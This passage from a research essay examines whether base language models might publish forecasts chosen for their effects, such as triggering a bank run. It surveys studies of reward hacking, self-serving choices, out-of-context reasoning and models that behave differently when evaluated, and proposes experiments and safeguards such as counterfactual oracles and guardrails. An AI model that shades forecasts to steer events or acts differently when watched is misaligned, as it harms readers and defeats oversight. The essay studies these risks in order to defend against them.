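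Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day, and who is on the way to making an assertion but has not quite made one. Their case rests partly on training that rewards true answers, and partly on the fact that chatbots defend their claims and retract them when challenged. A base model has had no such training, and whether it defends or drops a claim may depend on whom it is depicting, so the comparison fits it less well.

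Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that even chatbots assert anything, because assertion at its best requires a speaker who cares about getting things right for the listener. Almotahari also presents the opposing case, including an example from Freiman and Miller. They ask why an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion if the same announcement from a computer does not, since it has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way. Almotahari replies that a machine without respect for its listeners passes on knowledge differently from a cooperative speaker. That may be right, but it gives no reason to think that passengers who heard the computer would not go to the gate.

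The bulletin's publisher is a more plausible speaker. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. When she asks for it, the request is her father's. They doubt that this helps with chatbots, since nobody in an ordinary chat has the father's role. A publisher who prints whatever the model writes under the newspaper's masthead does have that role. Butlin and Viebahn likewise consider AI systems that generate assertions on behalf of people. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that people must attribute the words to the chatbot itself to make sense of the exchange, which makes it harder to pass the responsibility to an owner. The objection is weaker for a printed column, because newspaper readers are used to holding the newspaper responsible for what it prints.

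A newspaper that quotes a real short seller's "95 percent" doesn't assert the figure, but the bank's depositors may still run. The publisher might likewise say that the column only quotes the analyst, but that defence is even weaker because there was no analyst to quote.

Treating the analyst as a fiction doesn't remove the effects either. Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that people who talk to a chatbot are engaged in make-believe. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) compares this to a friend telling you to look at Orion's belt. Neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky, but the pretence directs you to real stars. Similarly, a depositor can know that the analyst is made up and still use the 95 percent figure to judge the bank.

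*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that characters in conversations with language models at least plausibly have beliefs and desires, on the grounds that attributing such states is the most efficient way to predict how the conversation will go. The paper answers Jonathan Birch, who regards the lasting character as an illusion because separate copies of a model in different data centres may produce successive replies. If Keeling and Street are right, the simulated analyst might itself assert the forecast. But the characters they describe arise from an exchange in which user and model each try to anticipate the other, and a bulletin that a model completes in one go involves no exchange.

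None of these answers changes the bank's chance of failure. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, show how the two questions can have separate answers. They hold that a base model, as a simulator, has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, which is close to the simulator reply. But they also say that once role-play has real effects, through a user or through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". They write that a user tricked into sending real money to a bank account would find little consolation in learning that the culprit was only playing a role.

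Calling the forecast role-play therefore settles little, and Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use the term in different and potentially contradictory ways. A more useful test is whether the printed number depends on the effects of publishing it. Suppose the prompt says that depositors in this town distrust the column and do the opposite of what it suggests. A well-simulated short seller now prints 0.05, because that number will make the bank fail. The forecast has changed because its consequences, as the model represents them, have changed. By this test, the model and the program that samples from it together issue an influence-optimized forecast, even if only the character wants the bank to fail.

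### One bulletin and many

The argument depends mostly on the first two premises. The fourth is hard to deny once the report includes its label and the source has no other way to affect the bank, and the publisher decides whether the third holds. The main uncertainties are how often a prompt leads the model to depict someone who chooses forecasts for their effects, and how well that person's beliefs about the readers match the actual readers.

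Even when all four premises hold, they hold for only one report and don't imply that the model will go on to behave as the short seller would. Suppose a model and a real short seller each write about twelve different banks, and both print 0.95 in the first bulletin. The first bank is in equal danger from either. Each of the other eleven has a 0.86 chance of failing if the short seller writes about it, so about 9.5 of them fail on average. The model begins each bulletin afresh, with the weights from the four-analyst table, so it prints 0.95 only 13 percent of the time. Each bank it writes about then has an average failure chance of about 0.17, and about 1.8 of the eleven fail, compared with 1.1 if nobody published anything.

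A publisher can accidentally remove this difference by including the earlier columns in each new prompt. The first forecast of 0.95 then shows that the author is the short seller, because none of the other three analysts would have printed it. The model continues in the short seller's voice, and the later columns are as dangerous as the first. Here the persistence comes from the prompt, so the publisher can end it by leaving the earlier columns out.

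Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of commitment with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a model says it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and finally names the object. If the user has it generate that last answer again, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, not to the model itself. On that view, two bulletins that the same model writes from separate prompts have different authors.

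In an experiment on instruction-tuned models, the same sentence led to different behaviour depending on how the model had been trained. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. They then wrote into the model's own turn a claim that the figure would have believed but that is now known to be false, such as that an invisible ether carries light waves, and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Versions trained on 300 answers in character stood by the claim 14 percent of the time. Versions trained more thoroughly, using a written account of the character's voice and worldview, stood by it 62 percent of the time. They also relied on such claims in later reasoning 70 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the first group.

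A reader who saw only the opening claim would have been equally misled by either version. The difference appeared only when the conversation continued. These were claims of fact from models with further training, so the percentages are weak evidence about forecasts from base models. Still, a publisher who sees one alarming bulletin is in the same position as that reader.

One such bulletin is also weak evidence of a lasting aim. Suppose the publisher thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a lasting aim of sinking banks. With that aim, it would print 0.95 in 90 percent of bulletins; without it, in 13 percent. A single 0.95 would raise the publisher's estimate from 1 percent to about 6.5 percent. Three in a row, each from a fresh prompt, would raise it to about 77 percent.

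## What experiments on language models show

No published experiment seems to have varied who would read a base model's forecast of an event that the forecast could affect. The closest studies cover only part of this situation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gave learning programs that weren't language models a way to change the data they would face later. Adding meta-learning, in which a second process tunes how a program learns, could lead the programs to raise their scores by changing the data.

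*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists selection of this kind among several ways a predictor could come to seek influence. A base model trained once on old text doesn't undergo this selection. The listed possibility that fits such a model is that it generalizes from historical text to seeking influence once it infers that it can affect the outcome. Whether this happens to forecasts depends on whether base models can infer how people will use their text, whether a depicted author's aims change what the models write, and how well the models forecast. Experiments have examined these three questions separately.

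### Working out the readers from facts learned in training

A prompt can describe the bulletin's readers. Even if it doesn't, a model might work out who they are from training text about how publishers use language models. Using a fact from training that the prompt doesn't mention is called out-of-context reasoning. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of it in *Taken out of context*.

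Berglund and colleagues see out-of-context reasoning as a building block of situational awareness, which also requires a model to apply what it knows to itself. In their example, an amnesiac Brad Pitt reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but does nothing about it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. A base model could similarly have learned that newspapers print model-written forecasts but not connect this to the bulletin it is writing.

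Berglund and colleagues further trained base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one named Pangolin that answers in German. The descriptions contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then tested the models on how each chatbot would reply to 100 questions. When the training text repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the largest GPT-3 model got at most 6 percent right, which wasn't clearly better than the 2 percent it got before the extra training. With 300 different paraphrases, it got 17 percent.

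In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. The best model scored 9 percent. Even small models could repeat a chatbot's description when asked, but they were worse at acting on it. Berglund and colleagues concluded that base models of that generation had very weak situational awareness and didn't know they were language models.

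Another of their experiments shows how such facts can affect a model's behavior once training rewards their use. They applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter base model, with a reward of up to 1 for cheerful film reviews and a bonus of 10 for writing in German. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German. A model trained on text about Pangolin wrote in German 88 percent of the time after 500 reinforcement learning steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. A model without that training didn't learn to earn the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. By analogy, a model trained on text about self-fulfilling forecasts might quickly learn to make them if it were rewarded for accuracy on events it could affect, though ordinary base-model training includes no such reward.

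Later studies found stronger abilities, mostly in models with assistant training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer a fact that was only implicit in their training examples, and state it without reasoning step by step. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of invented chatbots, then showed it sample replies, from which it correctly identified at least one of the chatbots. A model would need a similar ability to recognize a half-finished bulletin as the work of a particular AI system. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices could report that they were risky.

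An experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), which Marks and colleagues describe, comes closest to the forecaster's situation. Hua and colleagues trained the assistant model Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when somebody is evaluating it. The model then added type hints when the prompt announced an evaluation or gave enough evidence to infer one. A similar experiment could train a model on documents that describe it as shading its forecasts only when people will read them.

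Recent evidence on base models is more limited. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that base models score above chance on questions about their own situation, and that instruction-tuned models score noticeably higher. It also finds that later training strengthens self-knowledge rather than creating it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that models recognize and react to their own generated text, but those models had further training.

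A current base model is probably more likely than GPT-3 to infer that a publisher will print its bulletin, since the web now contains much more text about language models. But none of these experiments shows a base model changing a forecast because of that inference. A sentence in the prompt about the column's readers is likely to affect the forecast much more.

### Whether an author's aims change what the model writes

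The experiments on AI-related training text show most directly that how a base model represents an author affects what it writes as that author. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced self-serving choices by adding documents about well-behaved AIs. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of such choices only from 45 to 51 percent, about what random choice would give. On the second set of questions, which had no matching documents, the rate stayed at 40 percent.

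The experiment is therefore good evidence that training text can make a depicted AI behave better, but much weaker evidence that it can make such an AI scheme. Tice and colleagues also lacked the resources to repeat the training from different random starting points.

Reward hacking has more in common with influence-optimized forecasting. A model that hacks its reward chooses an answer for the grade it will get, even if the answer defeats the purpose of the task. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained base models on invented documents about the assistant Claude. One set said that Claude often hacks its reward, and the other said that it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behavior. The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, along with sample answers that involved no cheating. The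 table shows how often two of the base models cheated.

| Base model | No extra documents | Claude often cheats | Claude never cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model in a series of sizes | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers. In the largest model, the share of responses with reasoning about how to maximize reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent after training on the documents about Claude cheating. Documents about AI forecasters that choose forecasts for their effects might similarly lead a base model simulating an AI forecaster to write out reasoning about those effects.

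The results varied by model. One model in the series didn't cheat more after training on text about a cheating Claude, and the smallest didn't cheat less after training on text about an honest one. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They used about 92 million tokens of text about the honest Claude and 150 million about the cheating one, and they note that smaller and more realistic sets of documents have yet to be tested.

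Further training can weaken these effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason. The documents still shifted the model's answers to multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on. But whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little consistent difference in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. Hu and colleagues likewise found that realistic assistant training removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviors.

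Other results show that some effects of the earlier training text last through assistant training. Tice and colleagues compared models that had the same assistant training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples made self-serving choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can develop different values from identical later training if they were first trained on documents about different sets of principles. The disagreement over whether effects last concerns assistants, though. A publisher who uses a base model gets whatever effect the training text has, because no later training has weakened it.

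These experiments changed how models depict AI characters, but there is also evidence that models reuse what they learn about human characters. Marks and colleagues describe internal patterns of activity that respond to secretive or flattering people in ordinary text. When researchers strengthen one of these patterns, the assistant becomes secretive or flattering. A base model that can represent a short seller's secrecy in this way can probably also represent the seller's wish for a lower share price, though nobody in these studies measured forecasts.

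The main evidence on whether a base model has aims of its own is the coin-toss test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the result it preferred and its base model didn't. The full test used 50 prompts that paired five tasks the assistant likes with five it dislikes and switched which task went with heads.

The tasks came from a study of what the assistant likes, so the test couldn't have detected an aim the assistant lacks. For example, a base model that preferred predictable events would have had no reason to favor heads or tails.

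### How well models forecast

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested ten models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Without search tools, the best scored 55 on an accuracy index where a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50. The models tested were assistants and specially trained forecasters, but a base model completing a bulletin also has no search tools, so any recent facts about the bank have to come from the prompt.

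Few studies directly compare base models with assistants on forecasting. *FOReCAst* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small OLMo models. On questions about when something would happen, the tuned version of OLMo-2 had an error score of 0.82, compared with 0.997 for the base version. *FOReCAst* warns that the sample was small and the gain may not be reliable.

More studies compare the calibration of base and instruction-tuned models, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, though not on forecasting questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found in six pairs of models that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percent but increased calibration error by 13.1 percent. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs on sorting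 requests by purpose and found that tuning made calibration worse in five and better in three. In one of the three, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066. Base models may often be better calibrated than assistants, but this depends on the model and the task.

Comparisons between language models and human forecasters can mislead because a model can match the humans by copying them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that the market's prices may be in a model's training data or search results. The paper proposes instead measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast.

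Developers also train models specifically to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matches the reported accuracy of larger leading models and is better calibrated. Another model, trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news articles, hasn't been tested in expert tournaments or with real money at stake.

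Scores on these tests wouldn't show whether a model can steer events. To set off a bank run, a short seller needs to know that an alarming figure will frighten depositors, but not whether the bank is sound. A model that is poor at predicting bank failures could still have learned from thousands of accounts of bank runs that such figures frighten depositors.

Finding a fixed point is harder, because the right number depends on which number is issued. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested four models on puzzles made of statements whose truth depends on one another in a circle, but which have exactly one consistent solution. The models called these puzzles contradictory 31 percentage points more often than matching puzzles without the circle. A model with this weakness might treat the fixed-point forecaster's problem as a paradox and give the undisturbed chance. It would affect a simulated short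 seller much less, because a short seller can pick a frightening number without solving for a fixed point.

### Why past questions can't reveal influence

When a test uses a past event, the forecast can't change the answer. The reaction function is flat, so a score-maximizing forecaster gives the same number as an honest one, and an outcome-driven forecaster gains nothing by choosing any particular number. Accurate answers about past events, however many, would therefore be consistent with any of these forecasters.

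The same applies to future events if the testers keep the forecasts private. A model might give honest forecasts throughout a private trial and start using them to steer events only when a newspaper publishes them.

A test that grades a model by its agreement with the forecasters it copies could count some influence as skill, because if those forecasters have shaded their numbers, the model will score higher by copying the shading.

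To measure how a forecast influences the outcome, a researcher has to control which forecasts reach readers. If a column gives a bank a 95 percent chance of failing and the bank fails, nobody can observe what would have happened if the column had said 5 percent.

### An experiment that could test for influence

A direct test needs events that forecasts can safely influence. Researchers could set up experimental banks in which volunteers hold tokens worth a little money and decide each round whether to withdraw them. Most of the work wouldn't need volunteers, because a base model's text depends only on its training and its prompt. A program could instead decide whether each bank fails, using a reaction function that the researchers choose.

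Suppose each prompt contains facts that put the undisturbed chance of failure at 0.40, along with a record of earlier forecasts and results that shows how readers respond. The reaction function has the same shape as in the running example, with a stable fixed point at its low value and another at its high value. The researchers could use three pairs of values:

| Who picks the number | Low 0.05, high 0.95 | Low 0.20, high 0.95 | Low 0.05, high 0.80 | Sealed forecast |
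| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst who corrects the forecast until it holds | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Friend of the bank | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Short seller | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Analyst who maximizes an accuracy score | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A sealed forecast stays in an envelope until the month is over, so it can't affect the bank, and even the short seller gains nothing by distorting it. The first two rows match because both forecasters end at the low fixed point. If the undisturbed chance is raised to 0.60, repeated correction leads the first analyst to the high fixed point, while the friend of the bank still publishes the low one.

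Using different pairs of values also helps to identify any aim the model itself has. Hubinger and colleagues expect a predictor that looks for a fixed point to favor one that is both stable and likely. If the model preferred predictable events, its forecasts would lean towards 0.95 with the second pair and towards 0.05 with the third, regardless of the depicted author. If it preferred bank failures, its forecasts would lean towards the higher value in both pairs.

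A different reaction function can expose forecasters who give up honesty for a better score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes one in which the event drifts towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)u.

Here u is the undisturbed chance and α is the strength of the drift. With u = 0.40 and α = 0.5, the only fixed point is 0.40, so an honest analyst prints 0.40 whether the forecast is public or sealed. A score-maximizing analyst prints 0 when the forecast is public, because doing so lowers the chance of failure to 0.20 and the expected squared-error loss from 0.24 to 0.20.

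The prompts would independently vary the author's stake in the bank, the number of depositors who read the column, and whether the forecast is sealed. Each combination would need many wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. The model should be an open-weight base model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the researchers need to read its probabilities and train it further.

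Tice and colleagues have released their models, which differ only in the text about AI they were trained on. If a simulated AI's motives come from that text, forecasts should differ between the models when the prompt names an AI columnist and be similar when it names a human. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and may be too weak to follow a reaction function, so the main test should use a larger model.

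For the written forecast, the researchers would record the probability the model assigns to every number from 0.00 to 1.00, which is much more efficient than sampling. If one version of a model printed 0.95 in 5 percent of bulletins and another in 9.5 percent, the researchers would need to sample about 520 bulletins from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But if the simulated analyst reasons for a page before giving a number, they would have to sample the reasoning.

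Researchers would also put each number into the bulletin and measure the model's probability that a later news item reports a failure, to test whether its predictions reflect the reaction function. This probability needs correcting, because a forecast of 0.95 is also evidence that the analyst knew something bad about the bank. Suppose that after a forecast of 0.95, the model gives failure a probability of 0.60 if the forecast was sealed and 0.90 if it was published. A sealed forecast can't affect the bank, so only the difference of 0.30 reflects the influence the model predicts.

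If this difference is close to zero for every number, the model isn't accounting for the column's effect on the bank. In that case, a forecast without steering would not be evidence about its aims.

Another comparison would test whether the model acts on facts about its own readers. The researchers would train two copies of the base model on documents about how people use its forecasts. The first copy's documents would say that depositors read the forecasts at once, and the second's would say that nobody opens them until the month is over. Both copies would then continue the same bulletin from 2009, in which a human analyst writes a sealed forecast.

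The analyst in 2009 can't know about a language model's readers, so both copies should print the same number if the model only depicts the analyst. However, training on documents about published forecasts might make a model more likely to simulate influence-aware authors in general. A third copy, trained on documents about a different model's published forecasts, would show how large this effect is. The researchers should also check that each copy can identify which documents are about itself, because otherwise finding no difference would mean little.

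If the simulator reply is right, published forecasts should vary with the depicted author's stake and the readership, and the short seller's forecast should match that of the bank's friend when both are sealed. The first and third copies should give the same numbers. If the simulator reply is wrong and the model has an aim of its own, its forecasts should still lean somewhat in one direction, whoever the depicted author is. That lean should be strongest in the copy that has learned that depositors read its forecasts, and it may persist even when the prompt says the forecast is sealed.

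The same-output argument is about what happens after a forecast is published, not which number the model prints. Testing it requires the volunteers, because a program that used only the number to decide a bank's fate would make the argument true by design. The researchers would collect forecasts from people paid to act as short sellers, from the base model simulating short sellers, and from a random-number generator. They would assign these to banks at random and publish them all under the same label. If the argument is right, banks that received a forecast of 0.95 should fail at the same rate for all three sources.

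The simulated short sellers might still bring down fewer banks overall than the human ones, if they print such numbers less often.

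## Ways to keep influence-optimized forecasts out

A publisher who uses a base model can take precautions before anyone runs such experiments. The easiest is to reword the prompt. The publisher could also take the forecast from something other than the simulated forecaster's words, or replace the base model with a differently trained system.

### Prompts that remove the forecaster's influence

Suppose the prompt says the analyst's forecast will stay in a sealed envelope until the month ends. A short seller whose reputation depends on accuracy should then write the undisturbed chance, 0.10. If the publisher prints that figure, it still reassures the real depositors, but nobody chose it for that effect. The figure is of limited use to them because it describes a month in which they never read it.

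The analyst also has to believe that the envelope will stay sealed. A short seller with no reputation to protect loses nothing by writing 0.95 and gains if the number leaks, so a careful prompt would also give the analyst a reason to care about accuracy.

Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that describe a world in which nobody sees the model's output. They point out that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer a strange explanation, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. They prefer a lottery in which people commit in advance to ignoring the prediction if a random number generator produces a certain number. The prompt then includes that number as the result.

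An unlikely draw is suspicious too. Suppose the "ignore" number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up, and the model thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody rigged the generator to produce it. Once the number comes up, the probability of rigging is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

It would be only 0.0002 with a coin toss instead of the 1 in 1,000 draw, so the prompt should describe a likely draw. Even then, writing in the prompt that people used a random generator can't make that true in the world the model predicts.

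Other models that predict this one are a more serious problem. Suppose a rival website runs a model that predicts the forecasts in the sealed column, and publishes its predictions. If they are usually right, depositors will learn of a short seller's 0.95 even though the column is sealed, so the short seller again has a reason to choose a forecast that influences them. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems.

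An early date is an easy way to describe such a world. No AI columnist could have written a bulletin in 2009, and a model that knows it is running years later also knows that its forecast can't affect a bank in 2009. But human analysts in 2009 had readers they could influence. A simulated short seller from that year still writes 0.95 to scare that year's depositors, and if the publisher prints the figure about a bank today, today's depositors see the same 0.95. A past date therefore helps against AI authors and any aim of the model's own, but the prompt still needs the envelope to guard against a human author who tries to steer readers.

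Past dates also limit what the publisher can ask. Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking about the short period between the latest training text and the model's construction. They also discuss giving the model an altered past, for example by presenting a current bank's accounts as accounts from 2009. This allows many more questions, but the model may have learned too firmly what really happened that year for the alteration to work. Past dates don't rule out every indirect influence either. A model might reason that similarly trained models will make similar forecasts, and choose a forecast that would come true if they all made it.

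Ideally, a predictor would never take its own influence into account, whatever the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues call this consequence-blindness. They don't know whether ordinary training favours it, and they find it hard to define because a prediction can affect events through other AI systems or by changing what people ask next. It also wouldn't solve the problem of the simulated forecaster, because a consequence-blind model will still depict an analyst who thinks about consequences whenever such an analyst is the most likely author of the text.

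### Training on answers that nobody read

The lottery comes from an earlier proposal for training. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system's operators hide an answer from everyone and send it to an automatic checker. The checker waits for the event and grades the answer. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

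R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the operators hid the answer and 0 otherwise. Only hidden answers count, and a hidden answer can't affect F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody read the predictions, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

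The oracle's error fell to zero only on unread predictions. For the company that would have earned 6, the only correct published forecast is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle never learns to give it because it gets no feedback on published predictions. If its unread predictions are perfect, its average squared error on published ones is about 19.

As with a counterfactual oracle, nobody reads a base model's predictions during training, but the base model is scored on whether its number matches the author's rather than the outcome of the event. To turn a base model into a counterfactual oracle, a developer would have to train it further, scoring its written forecasts against events in cases where the forecasts stayed hidden. This should reduce the weight on authors who use forecasts to steer events, because steering doesn't make an unread forecast more accurate. The model must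 not be able to tell in advance which forecasts will stay hidden, or it could learn to be accurate in those cases and keep writing influence-optimized forecasts in the rest.

The training also needs questions that somebody can settle without reading the oracle's answer. An oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment works learns nothing useful unless doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what happens once people have read the second answer, as in the rival-website problem.

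Their other design restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people consider safe. This could stop an oracle from writing a persuasive letter. It does little to protect the bank, because a two-digit number is enough to start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the design works worst for questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Replacing the written number with a model probability

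The publisher can also bypass the simulated forecaster and print the probability that the model gives to later news of a failure, so that the forecaster's motive no longer determines the number. But some people who write news also want to influence their readers.

Suppose that one in ten later reports about the bank comes from people who have bet against it and would announce its failure whether or not it had failed. If the bank's real chance of failure is 0.05, the probability that a report announces a failure is

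0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145.

A perfect model of news reports reproduces the 0.145. The programmer could reduce this problem by asking about a more reliable text, such as a regulator's list of closed banks.

Influence can also enter through the events the text reports. If the model infers that the newspaper will print this probability, an accurate answer must again be a fixed point, meaning a probability that is still accurate once printed. Both 0.05 and 0.95 are fixed points, and reading the probability directly doesn't determine which one the model will give.

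The programmer might try to prevent this by adding to the prompt that no forecast about the bank appeared that month. The model's predictions will then also reflect whatever could have led somebody to write that sentence. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of learning that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. A newspaper's remark that it printed no forecast might similarly imply that the bank's lawyers had stopped one, which would raise the model's probability that the bank fails.

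### The Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Scientist AI, a system that estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing text. The design comes from the nonprofit LawZero. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's guiding principle as separating understanding from any preference about how the world turns out.

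The core of the system is a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements such as "the bank will fail in May". Developers train it towards a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad starting assumption about how the world might work and a fixed collection of data. Before training, another program converts the raw text into records, treating direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts and nearly everything else as claims, each with its source and date. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor learns that the website made this claim and has to judge separately whether it is true.

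A short seller's column becomes a record that a certain columnist wrote "95 percent", and the predictor has to explain why. Suppose that one bank in ten will fail, and ignore the effects of publication for now. An honest analyst who has seen the accounts prints 0.95 for 80 percent of the banks that will fail and 2 percent of the others. A short seller prints 0.95 for 90 percent of banks of either kind. By Bayes' rule, the right probability of failure after reading "95 percent" depends on who wrote it:

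| Author of the column | Probability that the bank fails |
| --- | --- |
| Certainly the honest analyst | 0.82 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.17 |
| Certainly the short seller | 0.10 |

A base model continuing the short seller's column would output 0.95 nine times out of ten. The Scientist AI's predictor should attribute that figure to the short seller's motive and keep its own forecast at 0.10. This part of the design most directly addresses the simulated-forecaster problem, because the predictor doesn't answer by continuing anyone's column.

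To train this ability, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for each record. For a record of somebody claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among these statements. The predictor then has to give x a probability even on subjects where the data contain only claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain claims well, since one fact can account for what many unconnected people write. This is plausible for the properties of a chemical compound but less clear for a bank run, where people's claims help cause the run.

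The protection also depends on what the user asks. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor would keep enough information to recover ordinary next-word prediction. A user could therefore ask what the short seller's column will say, and the correct answer would be 0.95. If a publisher printed that number as a forecast, readers would again be getting an influence-optimized forecast.

The training rules target the predictor's own motives. Developers may not reward or select a predictor for what its answers cause after release. They may not even choose between saved versions by comparing how well each predicted later events. Events after release can enter a later predictor's data, but only as ordinary records.

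The design also distinguishes releasing a forecast from learning that somebody made one. The predictor answers questions of the form

Q(failure | do(release p)),

where "do" again means that somebody sets the forecast to p. With good training, this gives the reaction function f(p) without treating p as evidence about the bank's accounts. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching it partly with small artificial cases in which a prediction affects the outcome. This could also reduce the drift that comes from retraining a model on the results of its own column, since the predictor could learn that a bank failed because of the column.

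Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, selects which forecast to release, rather than the predictor itself. The scaffold uses the predictor's answers to look for a fixed point. If there are several, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, which in the bank case gives 0.05.

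That 0.05 is still an influence-optimized forecast, but people wrote and can inspect the rule that selects it. If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can release the number closest to the chance of failure that would result from releasing it. When a regulator rescues the bank at any forecast of 0.5 or more, that number is 0.50. It leads to a rescue, which leaves a 0.05 chance of failure, so the forecast is off by 0.45. A forecast of 0.49 would be almost as close, but there would be no rescue and the bank would almost certainly fail.

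A further check, the guardrail, compares releasing a forecast with releasing nothing. It uses log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)) for a probability q, and blocks any forecast that would raise the log-odds of a named harm by a set limit or more. If the named harm is the bank's failure, the changes are as follows:

| Forecast released | Chance of failure | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0 |
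| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | +5.14 |

A limit of 1 would block the two dangerous forecasts. But someone has to name the harm in advance, and several permitted forecasts can add up. With a limit of 0.5, five columns that each add 0.4 would all pass and together raise the chance of failure from 0.10 to about 0.45. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open how to set a limit for a whole series of releases.

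Their main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. It states that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

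The bank case is very different because one wrong number can start a run. With the same 1 in 100 chance, a single error is not rare. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so their argument gives a publisher little assurance about a single column. In practice, no one can directly compute C or R either.

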